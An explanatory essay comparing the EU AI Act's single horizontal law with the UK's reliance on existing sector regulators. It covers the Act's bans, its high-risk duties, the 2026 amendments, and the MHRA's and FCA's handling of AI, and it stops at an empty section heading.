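# Hybrid AI regulation: combining the EU's general AI law with the UK's sector-by-sector approach

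## The choice between one AI law and many regulators

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through one statute, the AI Act, which applies across the economy and puts heavier duties on riskier uses. The United Kingdom (UK) has no such statute. Its government issued non-binding principles and left existing regulators to apply them, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in lending. Companies that develop the most advanced models can choose whether to work with the UK government's testers. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued for a hybrid of the two systems in *AI Regulation in Europe* (2023), and members of the UK Parliament have since proposed designs that combine the same elements in different proportions.

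### The vocabulary

Horizontal regulation applies one set of rules to a technology in every sector of the economy. The EU's general product safety law does the same for consumer goods, so sellers of candles and bookcases have the same duty to make sure their products are safe. Under sectoral regulation, each sector has its own regulator, which makes and enforces rules for that sector alone. An aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft designs, licenses pilots and inspects airlines.

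Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, traces the term "horizontal", for a single general AI law, to the EU's explanatory memorandum, and "context-specific", for regulation by sector, to UK policy documents. It also lists alternatives, including "omnibus" and "sectoral", "bundled" and "unbundled", and Israel's "lateral" and "modular". Supporters of the two approaches disagree about where the harm comes from. The European Commission, the EU's executive, justified a common package of duties by five features that it believed caused the problems: opacity, complexity, autonomous behaviour, continuous adaptation and unpredictability, and dependence on data. If those features cause the harm, they cause it in hospitals and banks alike, and one law can deal with them. On the context-specific view, AI mostly reproduces problems that each field already had, so a biased lending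 model is primarily a lending problem, and people who understand lending should write the rule for it.

Park favours context-specific regulation, which influences how the paper describes the horizontal approach. Park says horizontal regulation assumes that all AI systems are alike. But Park also reports that the AI Act sorts uses by risk, bans some and leaves others with much lighter duties, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

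Principles-based regulation states broad aims, such as fairness, and leaves regulators or firms to work out the detail. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to treat their customers fairly without listing every unfair act, though it also sets specific rules, such as capping the cost of payday loans at 0.8 per cent a day. Principles can be legally binding. The authority can fine a bank that breaches the fair-treatment principle, whereas the UK's AI principles have no legal force of their own.

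Under self-regulation, firms set and police their own standards without a legal duty to do so. In the American film industry, for example, a body run by the studios' trade association decides which films carry a warning for parents, and no law obliges a studio to submit a film. Under co-regulation, the law sets the aims, private bodies or firms write the detailed standards, and a public authority can enforce them. In British television advertising, for example, Parliament gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, the job of keeping harmful and misleading advertisements off the air. An industry committee writes the code, the Advertising Standards Authority handles complaints, and Ofcom can fine a broadcaster that keeps ignoring the rulings.

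Hybrid regulation combines binding rules for all sectors with either detailed rules and enforcement by sector regulators or industry codes that have legal effect. British workplace safety law has worked this way since 1974. One statute puts a general duty on every employer. The Health and Safety Executive enforces it in factories, the Office of Rail and Road on the railways and the Office for Nuclear Regulation at nuclear sites. Approved codes of practice fill in the detail, and an employer who is prosecuted after departing from a code has to show that they met the duty some other way. Hybrid regulation overlaps with co-regulation, since a code that industry writes under a cross-sector statute fits both descriptions.

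### Reach, force and timing

Hacker contrasts EU law with a UK approach that is "more sectoral and self-regulatory". "Sectoral" refers to how much of the economy a rule covers, and "self-regulatory" to whether anyone has to obey it. Regimes also differ in when their rules apply. A firm must meet an ex ante duty before it sells or uses a product, as a drug company must obtain a licence before it sells a medicine. An ex post rule applies once harm or a breach has occurred, as when an injured patient sues.

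Reach, force and timing vary independently, as a few ordinary regimes show.

| Regime | Reach | Force | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general product safety law | Most consumer products | Binding | Before sale, with recalls afterwards |
| Aircraft certification | One sector | Binding | Before the aircraft enters service |
| Britain's Equality Act 2010 | Nearly every sector | Binding | Mostly after discrimination has occurred |
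| American film ratings | One industry | Voluntary | Before release |

The AI Act is broad and binding, and its main duties are ex ante, meaning they apply before any harm occurs. The provider of a high-risk system (the firm that develops it or sells it under its own name) must check it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The UK's approach is harder to classify, especially on timing. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) that the UK laws that could apply to AI do so mainly at the point of deployment, and that regulators lack the power to test systems before release or to block a release. The committee was criticising both the timing of the rules and who carries the duty, since rules at the point of deployment fall on the hospital or employer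 that uses a system, not the company that designed it. Deployment rules can still be ex ante, as when a hospital must vet a diagnostic tool before using it on patients. The finding is also too sweeping for medical devices, because software that counts as a device must meet safety requirements before sale in the UK as well.

A hybrid can change one of these answers and leave the others alone. The UK government's 2023 plan left open a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to its principles, as Computer Weekly reported. Three years later, a speaker in a House of Lords debate was still asking for a similar duty (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker wanted a "relatively short piece of legislation" that would oblige existing regulators to adopt the principles, passed quickly enough to avoid the seven years of talk the speaker associated with the Online Safety Act. Such a law would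 give the principles more force without creating a new AI regulator or a new check before sale. The duty would bind regulators, so it would affect firms only through what their regulators did in response.

Other proposals combine more changes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a new regulator for the development of the most advanced AI, working from flexible principles. This regulator would cover a technology rather than a sector, and it would act earlier than regulators who look at how people use a finished product. One argument for such a body is that general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks and go into many products, so no sector regulator is clearly responsible for them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights would change reach, force and timing together, with a statute that grades duties by risk,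 prior approval for some high-risk systems, and a single AI oversight body that could penalise wrongdoing.

### Legal certainty and enforcement capacity

Much of the argument between these designs is about legal certainty and enforcement capacity, both of which every regulatory system needs. Legal certainty is the degree to which a person can know in advance what the law requires and how authorities will apply it. Enforcement capacity consists of the powers, money, staff and technical skill that an authority can use to find breaches and act on them.

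Making a law more certain can make it less flexible, and vice versa, as road traffic law shows. A driver who sees a limit of 30 miles an hour knows exactly what speed is allowed, but an officer with no other rule to rely on can do nothing about someone driving at 28 past a school in thick fog. An offence of careless driving covers that case and many others the statute's drafters did not foresee, but drivers have to learn what counts as careless from later decisions by police and courts. The choice is harder for AI because the products change faster than parliaments amend statutes. Precise rules therefore go out of date, but replacing them with vague ones leaves firms unsure how to comply.

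Capacity depends on more than powers, and its other parts involve similar trade-offs. A safe harbour is a rule that treats a firm as compliant, or shields it from penalties, if it follows a stated procedure or code. This gives firms certainty but weakens the authority's power over a firm that follows the code and still does harm. Advance guidance takes staff time away from inspections. Dividing the work among specialist regulators adds expertise but risks inconsistency. A medicines regulator probably knows more about diagnostic software than a general AI authority would. But the UK has at least 13 regulators with remits that touch AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and they may interpret "fairness" differently. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the UK government's 2021 National AI Strategy listed contradictory approaches across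 sectors and overlapping mandates among the drawbacks of relying on existing regulators.

More funding can ease the trade-off between clear rules and effective enforcement, because it lets a regulator publish clearer guidance and also carry out more inspections. A country can also end up short of both. *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (Holmes, 2026) argues that this has happened in the UK, where the rules lack clarity and consistency and the regulators who must apply them lack capacity and expertise. Lord Holmes was making the case for an AI bill, so this criticism is to be expected. The regulators partly supported it at a parliamentary hearing in February 2026. Computer Weekly reported their warning that statutory powers alone would not be enough and that they needed more funding and closer cooperation. Their view deserves some weight because they would have to do the work, though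 public bodies often say they need more money.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards and national authorities they depended on were not ready, and legislators postponed the date only days before it arrived.

### From the Commission's proposal to the calls for a UK law

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation, based on five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, according to Szczepański's European Parliament briefing, *The United Kingdom and artificial intelligence* (2024). Hacker's chapter, published in October 2023, assessed a draft of the Act, as EU negotiators were still settling the text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission. The Commission proposed amendments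 on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and Council agreed on them in May 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Legislators adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. It kept the Act's risk-based structure but postponed the high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, these duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In the UK, two parliamentary committees called for more legislation that autumn. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September, describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and calls for a dedicated AI bill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by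 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety and recommends ways to close them, including new statutory powers.

The UK government has not committed to a general AI law. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, set out four guardrails for international agreement. It also offered AI companies the help of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models but has no regulatory powers. It did not include a general AI bill. A day later, campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*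 (2026) that the official reply to the human rights committee, due on 14 November, had still not appeared.

Supporters of a single law argue that AI creates similar risks wherever people use it, so binding duties should apply in every sector, and the strictest should apply before a system reaches the market. Supporters of the UK approach argue that the regulators who know each field should judge AI by its effects in that field, under broad principles they can adapt as the technology changes. Supporters of a hybrid want to combine binding rules for all sectors with sector regulators or industry codes, and to use safe harbours to make compliance easier.

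## The case for one law across all sectors: the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems mostly by how they are used. A program that sorts holiday photographs and one that sorts job applications may share most of their code, but only the firm that sells the recruitment tool has to check its data for bias, document how it works and give users a way to overrule it. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes the levels of risk as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans unacceptable practices, places its main duties on high-risk systems and sets transparency duties for limited-risk ones. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

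The Commission believes that most AI systems pose little or no risk, and the Act barely regulates them. The maker of a spam filter or a chess program needs no assessment, registration or label. The only general duty left is to help staff understand the AI they work with, and the 2026 amendments weakened it. Firms used to have to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it.

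The Act applies to any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the provider is based, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It also applies to foreign firms if people in the EU use what their systems produce. It does not cover military, defence or national security systems, systems built solely for scientific research, or people who use AI in their private lives.

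### Banned practices

Article 5 lists the practices that the EU considers too harmful to allow. Eight bans have applied since February 2025:

- manipulating people, by subliminal or deceptive techniques, into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- scoring people on their social behaviour, where the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
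- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- building face databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras without a specific target
- reading emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar traits
- live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification by police in public places

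Several of these bans have exceptions. Police may still use live facial recognition to search for missing people or victims of abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours and delete everything if approval is refused.

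The 2026 amendments added bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, as "nudifier" apps do, and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. (The Commission's page counts them as one ban and so lists nine in all, though the statute has them as two separate points.)

The new rules can apply even to ordinary image generators that were not built to produce such pictures. A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system intended for this material. It also breaks them if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without much technical tinkering and it has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A user breaks them only by setting out to make the material. The recitals, the opening paragraphs that give the law's reasons, list cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output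 as possible safeguards. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it does not apply to cartoons. It also does not apply to a virtual fitting room that keeps customers' intimate parts covered.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans usually qualifies because it is itself a medical device. For some of the listed products, such as cars and aircraft, the sector's own law sets most of the requirements instead.

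The term "safety component" was hard to apply, and the 2026 amendments narrowed it. A system that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but one that decides which lift should answer a call only makes the service quicker, so it qualifies only if its failure would put people in danger.

The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are specific. Under essential services, for example, the list includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, and includes pricing for life and health insurance but not motor insurance. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas without a new statute, provided they are at least as risky as those already listed.

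Article 6(3) then lets some Annex III systems out again. A system escapes if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- spotting departures from past decisions, such as a teacher's marks that suddenly turn harsher, without replacing the person's judgement
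- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating the documents

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, so a tool that ranks applicants by their likely performance stays high-risk even if the employer says a human makes the decision.

The provider judges for itself whether it qualifies. This is a weak point, because a firm that decides it qualifies avoids nearly all the duties described below. But it must write down its reasoning before sale, show it to the authorities on request and enter the system in a public EU database. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the registration duty, calling it crucial for public accountability, but reduced the amount of information a firm has to enter. Providers have also had little help in making this judgement. The Commission was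 supposed to publish guidance with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but in July it was still consulting on a draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

### What a provider has to do

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Annex III lists recruitment, and ranking is profiling, so the software is high-risk. Once the duties apply, the company will have to take roughly these steps.

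The company begins with risk management, which Article 9 describes as a continuous process over the system's whole life. It identifies the risks the software could pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. It removes what risks it can by changing the design, adds controls for those it cannot remove, and warns employers about the rest. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this. The company also tests the software before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance.

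The Act's data governance rules require training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. If the company trained its software on ten years of hiring decisions by firms that rarely hired women, it has to look for the resulting bias and take steps to correct it. Finding bias against an ethnic group may require data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally restricts. The Act therefore lets providers process such data under strict security when no alternative would work, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class.

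The company must write the technical documentation before the software goes on sale. It covers the design, the main choices and assumptions behind it, the sources of the data, and the test methods and results. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form. The software must also record events automatically so that somebody can later reconstruct what it did. It must come with instructions that state its accuracy and known limits.

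Human oversight depends partly on how the software is designed, because the employer's staff must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret a ranking, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer because a machine gave it. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

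The software must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack to an appropriate level. The company needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures that cover all of these requirements and name who is responsible for what. The software then undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Who performs the assessment depends on the kind of AI system.

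| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards) or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| All other Annex III systems, including recruitment and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in Annex I products | Whoever checks the product under its own sector's law, with the AI requirements added |

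The recruitment company therefore assesses itself. It signs a declaration that the software complies with the Act, attaches the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the software in the EU database. It keeps the paperwork for ten years.

After the sale, the company must collect evidence of how the software performs in use and have a procedure for reporting serious incidents. These include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking could count. If the company has reason to think the software no longer meets the requirements, it must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. A substantial change to the software requires a new conformity assessment, but software that continues to learn does not need one for changes the company described in advance.

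### Employers, other deployers and fines

The employer that buys the software is a deployer and has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, make sure any data it feeds in is relevant and representative, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If it uses AI to manage existing staff, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand. If the software seems dangerous, the employer must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

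Some deployers must also assess how an AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what could go wrong and how they will respond if it does, then send the results to the authorities.

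A deployer can become a provider without intending to. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to screen applicants has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, so it takes on all the obligations that the recruitment company has.

The transparency duties for limited-risk systems are much lighter. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it, though a discreet notice is enough for satire or fiction. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

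Article 99 caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of the main duties on providers and deployers, and of the transparency duties, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities false or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for a banned practice. Small and medium-sized firms face whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €280,000 for the same offence.

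Each member country decides how far to fine its own public authorities, which do most of the work in several Annex III areas, including policing, migration and justice. The fundamental rights assessment is also not among the duties subject to the 3 per cent ceiling, so the penalty for skipping it depends mainly on national law.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (16 June 2026). The amendments delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for Annex I products.

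| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on nudifiers and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
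| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The grace period applied only to providers whose generators were already on the market before 2 August 2026, and gave them four more months to start marking the generators' output. It did not delay the other transparency duties, and it has now run out.

A more lasting concession protects older high-risk systems. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. As the European Union explained in the amending law, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit can go on selling identical ones. The recruitment company could release its software in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Most software companies update their products too often for this to last, but the exemption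 gives them a reason to hold back improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### The arguments for a single law

Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that governments concerned about AI have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Defenders of the EU's choice also have to show why one set of rules should cover all sectors, since a country could instead pass binding AI rules for each sector.

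The Commission accepts that existing law gives some protection but calls it insufficient for the problems AI creates. Its main example is opacity: it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly in a job application or a claim for benefits. Equality law already forbids employers to discriminate, but a rejected applicant who does not know that software ranked the candidates, and who could not obtain its records, has little chance of proving a case. Logs, documentation and notices are meant to fix this, and they are useful for the same reason in a bank, a school or a benefits office.

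When Parliament and the Council amended the Act, they kept the Commission's reasoning that the harm comes from features of AI itself. They counted bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack among AI's inherent risks, and described the Act as a complement to product law. Their reasoning seems right about the records a system should keep. It is less convincing about what counts as accurate enough, since an error rate that is tolerable in a tool that suggests school courses would be alarming in one that dispatches ambulances. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves others to decide what that is. A government could also close many of the gaps without a single law, by telling each regulator to require logs and notices. The case for a single law is strongest where no regulator is well placed to do this. Recruitment is a fair example, because every industry hires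 people and few countries have a regulator for hiring software.

The same legislators also defend horizontal rules as a way to give people a "consistent and high level" of protection. A person who applies for a loan, a job and a university place deals with three institutions that answer to different authorities. Under the Act, each must tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system to help decide, and each system must allow a human to overrule it. Under separate sector rules, the applicant's protection would depend on how active each regulator had been.

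But the Act delivers this consistency only for the uses on its high-risk list. The high-risk rules protect people whose health insurer uses AI to set their premiums, but not people whose motor insurer does the same. That may be a sensible ranking of risks, but it still treats sectors differently. The concession for older systems also means that people's protection depends on whether the system assessing them was released in late 2027 or early 2028.

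Another argument for one law is that it prevents the single market from splitting along national lines. The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is titled as a regulation "laying down harmonised rules", and its legal basis is the treaty article on the internal market. According to its recitals, some member countries had already begun to consider their own AI rules, and diverging rules would fragment the market and leave firms less certain of their obligations. Without the Act, a company selling recruitment software across the EU could face up to 27 national laws, each with its own tests and paperwork, instead of needing one assessment and one CE mark.

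This is probably the hardest of the arguments to answer within the EU, but it matters little for a country like the UK, which already has a single national market. The Act also leaves some national differences in place. Member countries may pass laws that protect workers better and may restrict remote biometric identification further. They also set their own rules on penalties, within the common ceilings.

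Defenders of horizontal law also want the law to impose duties on the developer. A bank regulator supervises the bank, but the bank may have bought its scoring software from a company the regulator has never dealt with. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had the same worry about British law. The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, who chose the data and the design and is usually the only one able to change them. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and importers must confirm that the provider has done the conformity assessment. Suppliers of components must agree in writing to give the provider the information and access it needs. Since the 2026 amendments, a supplier that breaks this duty can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover.

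When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must normally help by handing over documentation and giving access for testing. But the developer has no such duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not put the system to high-risk use. A chatbot developer can therefore avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms. A customer who ignores that sentence is left with all of a provider's duties and little of the information needed to meet them.

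All four arguments are about the law's design. No firm has to meet the high-risk duties yet, so there is no record of what they achieve.

### Whether a firm can certify respect for rights

The Act's high-risk rules come from EU product-safety law. For decades the EU has regulated products such as lifts and toys by setting essential requirements. Manufacturers show that they meet these requirements, usually by following technical standards, and products with a CE mark can be sold across the EU. The Act applies the same method to discrimination, privacy and access to public services. Legal scholars, including Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, have objected that the method does not suit fundamental rights.

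A company selling recruitment software has to declare that the remaining risk is acceptable before it knows which jobs its customers will fill. Suppose the software shortlists 20 of every 100 men who apply and 15 of every 100 women. The company can measure that gap before sale, but it cannot say whether the gap is lawful, because under EU equality law this depends on whether the employer can justify the criterion behind it for the job in question. A preference for physical strength may be defensible for firefighters but would not be for accountants. Testing a lift cable does not raise this problem, because an engineer can load the cable until it snaps and get the same result in any country.

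The objection is stronger because of who carries out conformity assessments. Outside bodies check many of the physical products, whose dangers are relatively easy to measure, while providers check their own recruitment, credit and benefits systems, where the main danger is to people's rights and is harder to judge.

Supporters of the Act can reply that it does not ask providers to settle such questions. Equality and data protection law still apply in full, and nothing in the Act makes a CE mark a defence against a discrimination claim. A provider certifies only that it looked for bias, kept records, documented its choices and made oversight possible. Those records help the people who do decide about rights, because equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain the documentation they need for their work. The EU's legislators called this arrangement an important mechanism when they revised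 it in 2026. If technical standards neglect fundamental rights, the Commission can issue its own specifications. It can also extend outside assessment to the Annex III systems that providers now check themselves.

This answers a good part of the objection. A court or an equality body is better placed to judge the 20-to-15 gap if the company had to measure and record it. But the reply also relies on someone considering the actual setting before the system goes into use, and the Act requires only some deployers to do that. A benefits office and a bank that scores borrowers must assess the effect on fundamental rights, but a private employer that ranks applicants doesn't have to unless it provides a public service. Data protection law may still require the employer to carry out an impact assessment, but that law predates the AI Act.

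## The case for leaving AI to existing regulators: the UK approach

The UK government decided in 2018 to leave AI to the regulators already responsible for each field. A House of Lords committee had concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and ministers agreed (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, 2023). Some regulators then moved faster than others. The data protection regulator produced a guide to auditing AI, while the equality regulator issued no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021.

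### Five principles without legal force

The white paper of March 2023 gave every regulator the same five principles to apply:

- safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and resist attack
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should know when an organisation is using AI and be able to learn something about how it reaches decisions
- fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights
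- accountability and governance: someone identifiable should be responsible for it
- contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision

The white paper described AI by two characteristics that make it hard to regulate, rather than defining it precisely. AI is adaptive, because it learns from data and its logic can be difficult to trace, and autonomous, because it can make decisions without a person's continuing control. Regulators can apply this description to products that were unforeseen in 2023.

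The principles are not legally binding. As Roberts and colleagues point out, they gave regulators no new enforcement powers, and the government put off a statutory duty because it feared that acting too early would harm innovation. A principle therefore affects a firm only when a regulator connects it to an existing law. With fairness, for example, the regulator works out what the term means in its own field, finds an existing duty that covers it, and explains how that duty applies to AI. It then supervises firms under that duty and can fine them only for breaking the existing law.

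In February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The medicines and financial regulators both did so, and their plans show how much the result depends on the law a regulator already has.

### Software as a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays as a medical device, because its purpose is diagnosis. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 therefore apply, although they predate modern AI. Before selling the software, a company must have evidence that it is safe and performs as claimed. For riskier classes of device, an outside body checks that evidence. The MHRA can take an unsafe device off the market and prosecute the company.

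Most of the white paper's principles fit fairly easily into this system. Safety was already the purpose of device law. Fairness becomes a question of evidence, since software that works well on men's scans but badly on women's does not perform as claimed for half its patients. Labels and instructions provide transparency, and the manufacturer is accountable for the device. Contestability fits less well. A patient or doctor can report a faulty device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which may lead the agency to investigate the product, but a patient cannot use the scheme to have a diagnosis reconsidered.

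In June 2025, new regulations strengthened the checks on medical devices after sale. Manufacturers in Great Britain now have to collect and analyse data on how their devices perform in use, and the normal deadline for reporting a serious incident fell from 30 days to 15. The rules cover all medical devices, from hip implants to apps, but matter particularly for AI, which can become less accurate when a hospital replaces its scanners or starts treating a different mix of patients.

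The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a scheme in which developers and the regulator test products together to find out where the existing rules are hard to apply. In October 2025 the MHRA announced seven technologies for the second phase, including software that writes up clinicians' notes. Companies that take part must still meet the ordinary requirements before selling their products.

The agency is the UK's best example of an existing regulator dealing with AI, but it is asking for different laws. In its 2024 plan it acknowledged that many AI products fell into the lowest class of device, where manufacturers certify themselves, and proposed moving some of them into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare to advise on a new set of rules, and the commission took evidence from December to February.

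### AI in banks and insurers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already has broader law to apply. Since July 2023 its Consumer Duty has required firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". A lender whose AI steered people in financial difficulty towards its most expensive loans could breach that duty even if no one could explain how the model worked, and the FCA would not need to decide whether the software counted as AI.

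Two other parts of financial regulation provide much of the accountability and redress for decisions made with AI. Under the senior managers regime, named executives are personally responsible for particular areas of a firm's business, so they cannot avoid responsibility by blaming an algorithm. A customer who thinks a decision was unfair can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. This form of redress existed long before the white paper recommended it, and it is much stronger than what a patient gets from the Yellow Card scheme.

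In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing rules. It offered firms help with testing instead. Its Supercharged Sandbox, which opened in October with the chip company Nvidia, gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to try a system in the market while the FCA monitors it. The first group in AI Live Testing, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the FCA planned to start a second group in April 2026.

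In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach that it said could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how well a senior manager has to understand a system to be responsible for it. Because the committee was asking the FCA to explain existing rules, its complaint was more about how the FCA uses the UK approach than about the approach itself. Also in January, the FCA began its own review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI might change retail finance in the longer term.

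### Which parts are binding

Only some of this is self-regulatory. A bank that ignores the Consumer Duty is breaking binding rules, while a model developer that breaks a published safety promise may face only bad publicity.

| Part of the UK approach | Legal force | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| The white paper's five principles | None | Nothing, unless another law covers the same conduct |
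| Medical device law | Binding | Recall, a ban on sale, prosecution |
| FCA rules, including the Consumer Duty | Binding | Fines, loss of permission to trade |
| Regulators' guidance on AI | Usually none of its own | Action under the law that the guidance explains |
| Audits and certificates from private assurers | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires them | Lost customers |
| Developers' safety commitments, such as those made at the 2024 Seoul summit | Voluntary | Bad publicity |

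Guidance is the hardest part to classify. It isn't self-regulation, because a regulator writes it, but a firm that disregards it has not necessarily broken the law. A firm that follows it has a good idea of what the regulator will accept. Roberts and colleagues cite the College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition, which tells forces in England and Wales how to use the technology within data protection and human rights law. The college could write it without waiting for a statute. Roberts and colleagues add that guidance protects people only as well as the law it is based on.

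Private assurance comes closer to self-regulation. Firms would pay auditors to check AI systems for bias or faults, much as they pay accountants to check their books, and a market in such checks would grow up around the regulators. Roberts and colleagues think the UK could lead here, but they also warn of "ethics washing", in which a firm buys an undemanding audit to look responsible. Accountants can check a company's books against agreed standards, but AI auditors lacked shared standards in 2023, so a clean report could mean very little.

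The arrangement is weakest where no sector regulator exists, as in recruitment. The government published guidance on responsible AI in recruitment in 2024, but employers and suppliers can ignore it as long as they comply with general law, mainly on equality and data protection.

### The AI Growth Lab and the government's position

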